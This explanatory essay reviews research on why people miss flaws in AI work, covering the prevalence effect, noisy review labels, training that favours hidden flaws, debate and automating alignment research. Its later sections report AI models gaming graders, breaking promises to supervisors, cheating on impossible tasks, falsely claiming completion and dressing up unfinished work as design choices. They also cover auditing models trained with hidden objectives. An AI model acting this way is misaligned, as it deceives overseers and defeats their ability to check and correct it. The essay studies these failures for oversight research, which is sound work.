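People are also worse at finding things that are rarely there, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, people who looked for a tool among overlapping, see-through pictures of objects missed it much more often when few of the displays contained one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one display in ten has one. The effect can be even stronger for extremely rare targets. In a baggage-screening game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

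*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to remove it, including having people search in pairs and making them respond more slowly. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also caused more false alarms.

Researchers explain the effect in several ways. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes evidence that people demand more proof before reporting a rare target, and stop searching sooner when they haven't found one. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct if allowed to change their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets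 are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

How far the effect applies to AI review depends partly on which explanation is right. Haste can hardly explain why programmers missed defects after nearly six minutes on a task, but giving up too soon or losing concentration might. The tasks also differ in that someone looking for a knife in a bag knows what a knife looks like, whereas a reviewer can look straight at a faulty line of code and not recognise the fault. Making flaws more common might keep reviewers alert, but it wouldn't teach them to recognise the flaws.

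The main AI experiments don't test the prevalence effect, because errors were common in all of them. Two thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect, and half of those defects were silent. The AI was wrong on 25% of Recchia and colleagues' questions and about 35% of Shi and colleagues'. By contrast, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. If the prevalence effect applies to checking AI work, people will catch a smaller share of such rare failures than the experiments suggest.

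Two other studies come closer to testing it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how often the drafts under review contained errors, but the reviewer was an AI model. When the researchers told the model the true error rate, it looked up about 1.5 more figures each time the rate doubled. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) concerns people, but they were labelling AI training data, not reviewing an AI's work. It points out that the labellers' misses are not random, so developers can't rely on extra labellers to cancel them out.

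*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that because of this effect, it may cost more to check an AI's work as the AI becomes more accurate. Fewer errors may still get through. If the number of errors in 1,000 outputs falls from 100 to 10 while the share that reviewers miss rises from 30% to 60%, the number they miss falls from 30 to 6. But people may also use a more accurate AI much more. In the paper's example, an agency receives three times as many applications because of AI, and better screening halves its error rate, so it makes 50% more harmful approvals.

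### How far the results apply

Most people in these experiments had little at stake. Shi and colleagues paid raters $15 for about an hour's work, and one of the programmers said the tasks felt unimportant, so there was no need to try as hard. People responsible for a real product might be more careful, but they might also be busier. Regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked less when in a hurry. Paying for correct answers did not solve the problem in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment. The doctors who reviewed messages to patients missed most of the planted errors despite their training.

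The programming tasks also involved writing only a single function, so they were much smaller than most real ones. Reviewing a large program is harder because there is more to read, although its developers may know it well enough to notice when something looks wrong. The 39% success rate also depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. Shi and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues avoided this problem by using mistakes that AI models had made. However, they chose questions because the models often got them wrong, and newer models may make different mistakes.

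The seven most experienced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects they faced, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference, so knowing how to program seems to have mattered more than being used to the tool. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had been wrong, and their success rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the automatic check, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw evidence of one. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, or from suspecting that the researchers had set traps.

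People can also be better than an AI at recognising certain dangers. In a study by Shi and colleagues, when the instructions to a household robot were specific, unassisted human committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet was right in 15 of the 16 disagreements. The committees' advantage on unsafe tasks therefore came partly from being more inclined to refuse, but that inclination is useful when accepting an unsafe task would be much worse than refusing a safe one.

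Showing people an AI's evidence without its conclusion may also help. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Jain and colleagues in which fact-checkers were better at judging when to rely on an AI if they saw the search results and evidence but not its verdict. This fits Recchia and colleagues' explanation, since reviewers are less likely to look for support for a conclusion they haven't seen. They could still be misled if the AI left out evidence against its conclusion.

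## What reviewers' errors do to measurement and training

Developers usually reuse a reviewer's verdict as a label for scoring automatic checkers and training new models. If reviewers miss a kind of flaw, developers may therefore choose the wrong checker, and may train a model whose mistakes are more often the kind reviewers miss.

### Scoring a detector against reviewers

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. Reviewers flag 60 of the flawed outputs and mistakenly flag 45 of the 900 sound ones. A developer uses these 105 flags as the reference standard for an automatic flaw detector. Precision is the share of the detector's flags that are right, and recall is the share of flawed outputs that it flags.

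A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 flawed outputs. The reviewers flagged only 60 of those, so the detector's precision against their labels is 60%. It also passes the 45 sound outputs that they flagged, so its recall is 60 out of 105, or 57%. A detector that copies the reviewers scores 100% on both measures although it misses 40 flaws, just as an AI judge scores perfectly by copying a panel's mistakes.

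| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector, scored against the reviewers | 60% | 57% |
| Copy of the reviewers, scored against the reviewers | 100% | 100% |
| Copy of the reviewers, scored against the truth | 57% | 60% |

This is not visible in the overall flaw rate. The reviewers label 10.5% of the outputs as flawed, which is close to the true 10%, because their 40 misses and 45 false alarms nearly cancel out.

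A developer who knew the reviewers' error rates could use the share of outputs they flag to estimate the share that are flawed. If reviewers flag 60% of flawed outputs, 5% of sound ones, and 10.5% of all outputs, and p is the true share of flawed outputs, then 0.105 = 0.6p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives p = 10%. The correction doesn't show which outputs are flawed, and the developer needs another source of information to find the error rates.

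### Planted flaws

One way to estimate reviewers' error rates is to plant flaws, as the studies of doctors and teaching videos did. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted flaws, their detection probability seems to be 60%. If they also find 60 real flaws, there are probably about 100 real flaws in total.

This estimate assumes that planted flaws are as hard to spot as real ones. If the planted flaws were easier to spot and the reviewers caught 45 of the 50, the developer would estimate a detection probability of 90% and 67 real flaws in total. It would then think the reviewers had missed about seven real flaws, when they had missed 40.

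Researchers have also planted flaws in whole models. In a 2025 "auditing game", Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting supposed biases in reward models. For example, the model recommended films unprompted. They also trained it not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, says that several teams succeeded but relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without access to the data failed.

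The game shows that people can find a well-hidden objective, but how often they would succeed depends on details of how it was planted. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Marks and colleagues had asked their model to continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour, and got useful information in 11.4% of samples. The same technique almost never worked on the new model.

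*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of planting methods more systematically, using 56 models that each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. An AI investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right. With its best tool, the investigator succeeded 58% of the time overall, but more than 80% on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations, the tool gave only a modest advantage, which largely disappeared when the researchers also used their stronger method of training models not to confess. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, resemble one that acquires a flaw by accident.

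There is some evidence that accidental flaws are harder to detect than planted ones. Earlier research by others had found that a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a secret trigger. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested such a probe on wrong programs from a model without any such planted behaviour, and it was hardly better than guessing. This may be because the trigger changes the model's internal activity in a way that an ordinary mistake doesn't.

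### Later outcomes

A developer can also wait to see which missed flaws cause trouble. In the example, reviewers pass 895 outputs, of which 40 are flawed. If half of these 40 cause trouble that somebody notices and traces back to the output, the developer will eventually hear about 20. That would show that an estimate of seven, based on crude planted flaws, was far too low.

This works only for flaws whose effects show up in time. It also gives no information about the 45 sound outputs that the reviewers rejected, because nobody used them. A developer who relied only on outcomes could learn that the reviewers were too lenient, but not that they were also too strict.

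### Estimating errors from disagreement

In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene described a way to estimate error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Several reviewers label the same outputs, and a statistical model treats each output's true status as a hidden, or latent, class. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues used this kind of model to reanalyse tests for melioidosis.

With three reviewers, the probability of a particular set of labels x₁, x₂ and x₃ is

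p·P(x₁ | flawed)·P(x₂ | flawed)·P(x₃ | flawed) + (1 − p)·P(x₁ | sound)·P(x₂ | sound)·P(x₃ | sound),

where p is again the share of flawed outputs. There are seven unknowns, namely p and two error rates for each reviewer. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of labels, and since the frequencies of these patterns add up to 100%, they provide seven independent facts. That is just enough, provided the reviewers do better than guessing. Two reviewers would provide only three facts for five unknowns.

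A computer can start from the majority verdict on each output and calculate how often each reviewer disagrees with it. It then gives more weight to the more reliable reviewers, revises its estimate of which outputs are flawed, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The formula multiplies the reviewers' probabilities together, which is correct only if their mistakes are independent once an output's true status is fixed, so that one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 flaws are invisible to all three reviewers, and that each reviewer independently catches 80% of the other 60. The reviewers treat the invisible flaws as they treat sound outputs, so the model classifies them as sound. The model's estimates are therefore 60 flaws and a detection probability of 80%, when the true figures are 100 and 48%.

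The model would fit these labels perfectly, so the developer would see no sign of a problem. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Statisticians can build models that allow for shared mistakes, but they can't use the labels alone to tell an output with a flaw that nobody sees from a sound one. Developers need planted flaws, later outcomes or a different kind of reviewer to tell them apart.

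### How training selects for hidden flaws

When developers train a model on reviewers' labels, the reviewers' errors affect the model itself. In the original example, the reviewers can see 60 of the 100 flaws. Suppose training removes 90% of those 60 and none of the other 40. In the next 1,000 outputs, the reviewers find six real flaws instead of 60, which looks like a 90% improvement, but the true number of flaws has fallen only from 100 to 46.

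| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible flaws | 60 | 6 |
| Hidden flaws | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flaws that reviewers catch | 60% | 13% |
| Chance that a flagged output is flawed | 57% | 11% |
| Chance that an output that passes is flawed | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The reviewers are just as careful as before and still wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. Their detection probability has fallen because training removed most of the flaws they could see. Anyone who uses only outputs that pass review is hardly any safer, since the reviewers would have caught those flaws anyway.

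This is a selection effect, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone. Training makes a mistake less likely when reviewers catch it and give it a low score, but not when they miss it and score it like a correct answer. Weeding rice by hand had a similar effect on barnyard grass. Farmers pulled up the plants they recognised and missed those that looked like rice. The plants they missed set seed, and over many generations the weed came to resemble the crop.

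Selection can also make hidden flaws more common. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, argues that training can gradually turn accidents into sophisticated deception if it discourages misrepresentation that people catch and reinforces misrepresentation they miss. Suppose that half of the 54 visible flaws that disappear are still present, but the model has learned to make them less noticeable. That leaves 73 flaws, of which reviewers catch only 8%. An AI might also learn to predict what reviewers will believe, like the human simulator in ARC's work, but selection can favour hidden flaws even if the AI doesn't learn to do this.

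### Goodhart's law

The selection effect is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials try to use them for control. In the example, the number of real flaws that reviewers found was a fair guide to the total before anyone trained against it, but a poor one afterwards.

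Even when reviewers' errors are random, selecting for high scores causes a milder problem, which is that the selected answers' scores tend to exaggerate their quality. Suppose the quality of answers and the random errors in their scores follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores three points above average will then, on average, be only 1.5 points better than average, because high scores come as much from lucky errors as from quality. Choosing high-scoring answers still improves quality. Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce answers that trigger them repeatedly.

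The participants in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* disagree about how accurate a measure has to be. One thinks a measure can safely be a little inaccurate as long as it is approximately right everywhere, and that the danger comes from situations where it is badly wrong. The other objects, recalling that at 20 they tried to read as many pages a day as possible and switched to lighter books. That seems to them like a failure of approximation, because the number of pages only roughly captured what they wanted from reading.

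The example arguably supports the first view. Page counts may have been a reasonable guide among the books this person used to read, but they were a bad one for the light books the person turned to because of the target. Overall accuracy is a similarly poor guide to the usefulness of the reviewers in the calculation. They label 91.5% of outputs correctly before training and 91.2% afterwards, but they are almost always wrong about the flaws that remain.

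### Learning to convince people

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in 2024, using small models that are now long out of date. In one task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task. They noticed that students usually wrote a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in a longer set.

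Training the model raised the students' approval of its programs by 14.3 percentage points but hardly increased the share that were correct. The students approved 47.9% of its wrong programs after training, up from 29.6% before. They spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all the tests the students wrote. Its code was also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on those tests.

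In the other task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to judge each reply. Training again made wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

However, the story task had serious problems. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll reported in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the training code had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information it needed for 86–88% of the questions. The reward model hadn't seen the stories at all. When the critics gave the full stories to both, and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the two reward models and didn't repeat the part with human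 judges. They also found truncated text in the programming task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

*Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and add that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they never rewarded the model for deceiving anyone.

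The critics seem right that the story experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would normally give the model enough information to answer. It does apply when neither the model nor its judge can tell which answer is right. Training can then improve only how convincing the answers are. When Fluri and colleagues provided the full story, answering correctly became a good way to earn a high score.

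### How much feedback can fix

The rise from 49% to 72% shows that imperfect feedback can remove many real flaws. Even in the pessimistic calculation, training removes 54 out of 100 flaws. It may remove more, because visible and hidden flaws often have the same cause. For example, a model that learns to read instructions more carefully may stop making some mistakes that no reviewer noticed.

If training removes a fraction a of the visible flaws and a fraction b of the hidden ones, the reviewers' new detection probability is

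60(1 − a) / (60(1 − a) + 40(1 − b)).

The share of remaining flaws that reviewers catch falls whenever a is greater than b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, training leaves 26 flaws, a 74% reduction, but reviewers catch only 23% of them, so the review is much less informative than it was. Developers therefore can't assume that a detection probability measured before training still applies afterwards. They need to measure it again, preferably with planted flaws of kinds that the training didn't target. Otherwise reviewers may keep catching 60% of the planted flaws while missing nearly all the real ones.

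### Models that side with the grader

Training can also produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what will earn a high score. This is hard to observe when what earns a high score is also what the developers want, because a model that simply does what they want would behave the same way. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the two conflict. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training.

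They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewards finishing a task by any means, while the company's leaders demand honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it complete its programming task.

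The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before it learned from the documents, so the striking change was in the copy that believed the grader wanted honesty. A developer who tested only that copy would have seen a mostly honest model, with no sign that its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted.

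The researchers found a similar trend with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their preferences among the other three changed comparatively little. However, the evidence for an increase was mixed in two of the four main tests.

These results come from intermediate versions of one fairly old model, without the safety training that might have changed its behaviour. The grader was also automated, so a model might not treat human reviewers the same way. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because working out what a grader will reward is useful in almost any training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from several organisations,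 introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common.

Models also exploit badly written tasks outside programming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score well by doing something its user didn't want. Every model they tested did this at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings.

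### Overselling on hard-to-check work

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes similar problems in everyday use. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts of large tasks and presented the work as finished. The problem was worst when no program could easily check the result.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model said it had kept the old versions for compatibility, which made an unfinished job sound like a design choice. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

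Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking and suspects that the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. The selection effect would predict this, since a grader is more likely to penalise a failed attempt at the hardest part than to notice that the part is missing. Adding a second AI as reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were often fooled by misleading write-ups, and that runs which cheated could look better to them while achieving less.

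Greenblatt doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his work, and attributes the behaviour mostly to habits learned in training. *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a forum post, similarly describes the behaviour as a reflex, because the models keep doing it even for users who plainly dislike it. A model trying to please such a user would presumably stop.

These are only Greenblatt's impressions, and he acknowledges that he gives models unusually difficult tasks and leaves them to work alone for long periods. The problem seems much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which his post inspired, found severe overselling in 1.8% of real coding sessions, though any measurement of this kind can miss the most convincing cases.

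Anthropic has released newer models since April. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it very likely to persist on work that human experts can't easily check, which includes much of alignment research. Users complain about the problems they notice, so companies have the strongest commercial reasons to fix those.

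### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number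 of users, who seemed to like it.

That trial was a weak check on this flaw because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had used in training. A flaw that users liked could raise scores in both training and the trial. Such ratings also record a user's immediate reaction. OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

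Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to weigh these impressions against measurements that looked favourable. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers' intuition was correct, although the measurements contradicted it. One reason may be that their impressions came from long conversations with the model, and its latest training had not optimised for those impressions. This supports keeping some human judgement out of training as an independent check for developers.

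A single success doesn't show how reliable such intuitions are, because testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose they feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones, and one update in ten is bad. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 31% chance of being bad. That would justify delaying a launch to find out what is bothering the testers, even if every measurement looked good. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on such impressions and test specifically for sycophancy.

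## Judging alignment research that is hard to check

AI companies increasingly hope that AI systems will do much of the research on how to align their successors. People would then spend less time doing alignment research and more time judging it. How well they could judge it depends partly on how much easier it is to check research than to produce it, and researchers disagree about that.

### Is checking easier than producing?

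The alignment researcher Jan Leike has argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. A programmer may struggle to find a bug in a long program but can usually confirm it quickly if an AI assistant points to the faulty line and explains the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' billing task, an assistant would only have had to suggest the one test that exposed the ignored refunds.

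John Wentworth doubts that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. Sudoku puzzles are hard to solve and easy to check, but they belong to NP, a class defined as the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Examples from this class therefore can't show that checking is easy in general. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can do this, since the program could print one word and finish. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts, so checking whatever program arrives is harder than writing one that halts.

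One critic replied that a buyer can ask for a program that obviously halts, or one that comes with a simple proof that it halts, and reject anything else. Similarly, someone who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler.

Wentworth answered that this strategy is less promising against an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. The critic thought somebody else could then point out the trick and the buyer would understand it. The critic said a more convincing example would be a security hole in real software that people struggled to confirm even after someone had explained it. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare.

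Each side seems right about a different claim. It is usually easy to confirm that a program has a bug once someone has found it, but much harder to confirm that the program has no bugs, because that claim covers everything the program might ever do. Fixing every bug an assistant reports improves the program, but when the assistant stops reporting bugs, the developer knows only that it found no more. A decision to deploy a powerful AI system depends on a claim closer to "this program has no bugs."

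Sending back unverifiable work is a good policy for a buyer who can get something verifiable instead. But if every alignment method that works depends on arguments that people can't follow, a buyer who follows this policy will end up with no working method.

Checking research may still be hard even when it is easier than producing it. Suppose a training method takes ten years to invent and its flaw takes two years to find. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on the method will miss the flaw.

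### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a form of scalable oversight that relies on people being able to confirm flaws more easily than they can find them. Two AI systems, both trained to win, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. If one system lies, the other can win by exposing the lie, so the judge only has to confirm the flaw.

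This could save the judge a lot of work. Suppose a debater supports a claim with ten steps, supports each of those with ten more, and so on for four levels. A judge who checked the whole argument would have to check 10,000 statements at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks one step to dispute at each level, so the judge sees only 40 statements and checks only the last one disputed. Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long that takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than NP.

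A correct verdict depends on the opponent finding the flaw in a bad argument, and real debaters don't play perfectly. If the opponent misses the flaw, the judge hears a persuasive argument and no good objection. Two copies of the same model may also share blind spots.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described a further difficulty, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A debater can make a long argument containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is really the product of two primes with about 300 digits each. The dishonest debater says it is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, then splits those numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. The opponent knows that the 600-digit number isn't prime, because fast tests establish this without finding a divisor. But the opponent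 doesn't know which range contains the divisor, so it has to guess. After four rounds of splitting and guessing, it has about one chance in 10,000 of still being in the right range. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a range with no divisor, and the dishonest debater will win.

The opponent in this example could also win by showing the judge the fast test. But an AI that has learned from millions of examples to recognise a wrong conclusion may have no such test to show.

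Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into steps. Its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true, without having to locate the flaw. The prover can challenge estimates it thinks are wrong. In a simplified case, an argument has 100 steps, and the estimator is sure that one is false but can't tell which, so it gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is too low. If the conclusion requires all 100 steps and the judge multiplies the estimates, the conclusion gets only a 37% chance, and the judge shouldn't accept it.

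Unfortunately, a sound argument with 100 steps would also drop to 37% if the estimator gave each step a 99% chance of being correct, though one with five steps would only drop to 95%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a good result only for "stable" arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the estimates are slightly wrong. It isn't clear how many important arguments about AI safety are stable.

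### Safety assessments that look convincing

Irving is also one of the four AISI researchers who wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which argues that existing methods of scalable oversight may not be enough. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving consider a plan in which developers start with AI agents that aren't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). These agents help align the next generation, which helps align the one after that, and people delegate more of the research each time. At each stage, someone has to produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent ever tries to sabotage the research.

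Their reason is that the assessment depends on hard-to-supervise tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. People can do some vague tasks reliably, such as recognising a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define what makes it one. It is much harder to judge what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a powerful one. Researchers have to make such judgements because they can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Instead, they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much these matter.

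Someone also has to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is initially estimated at 50%, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, even after reading all ten, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher, even though every paper may be correct about its own results.

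Reviewers can't always find such connections by comparing papers two at a time. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent of each other, but knowing two is enough to work out the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, for instance, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once. An AI agent could simplify the task by picking out a few key papers, but people would then have to trust its choice.

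Scientists have often misjudged evidence and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues credit these recoveries to repeated testing, and argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting their mistakes this way. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

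Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's mistakes in alignment research may be harder to spot than a person's. Training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to be wrong about the same things. They can also produce so much research that nobody can keep track of how the results depend on each other. Finally, the methods needed to align superintelligence may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

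The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes produce misleading work, but not that it is harder to detect than people's, since anyone who sets an impossible task knows that a claim of success is false. The point about shared weights is stronger, because a thousand copies of one model clearly have more in common than a thousand researchers. But developers can record everything an AI agent does and rerun it under different conditions, which is impossible with a human colleague.

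Training agents on related tasks that are easier to judge may not avoid the problem. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would become good at designing new ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that this training is only as good as the existing tests. Developers also couldn't tell whether the skill had carried over unless they could judge the new tests.

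The other option is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, as debate does. This may help, but some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, will still require judgement, and experts may disagree about them. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain results that depend on each other. Even the simplified 100-step argument has this problem. Each estimate of 99% is reasonable, but multiplying them gives a 37% chance that all the steps are true, when the real chance is zero.

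### Judging the work and judging how it was made

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he argues that people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, partly because they can evaluate much of it well. He is aiming for AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is a less demanding goal than superintelligence.

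Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader could check the equations, or could ask who wrote it, how they worked and whether their earlier books were reliable. Most people who trust a physics textbook rely heavily on the second kind of information.

The distinction helps explain why people may have to examine an AI's alignment research more thoroughly than a colleague's. They usually have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer and not just to win approval, but they may have less evidence of this kind about an AI. To solve alignment without AI help, people would have to be able to recognise a good solution when a colleague found one, but that ability may not be enough to recognise an equally good solution from an AI.

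Developers can also look for evidence about the process by studying how an AI behaves on work that people can check, and learning what predicts good behaviour on new kinds of work. They can examine the model's internal calculations too. A scheming AI could interfere with both methods by behaving well whenever it thought people could check, so Carlsmith treats detecting and preventing scheming as a particularly important part of evaluating the process.

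Carlsmith also thinks that some fields are easier to evaluate than others. In the easiest cases, researchers try to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because people have to judge whether an experiment was good and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments. Mathematicians can check proofs. In what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements have often lasted a very long time.

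He puts much of alignment research in the same category as ordinary science. The harder conceptual part includes developing threat models, overall strategies and safety cases. He proposes automating the empirical part first, then using it to improve the methods people need to judge the rest. For example, thousands of AI researchers could test different forms of debate on questions with known answers, or work on tools for reading a model's internal activity.

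Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments similar to those in this plan. Non-experts could use AI help to judge work in a field where experts know the answers. Researchers could also test agents on research problems that people solved only after the agents' training cutoff. The results would still have to carry over to questions that no expert can answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could confirm that directly.

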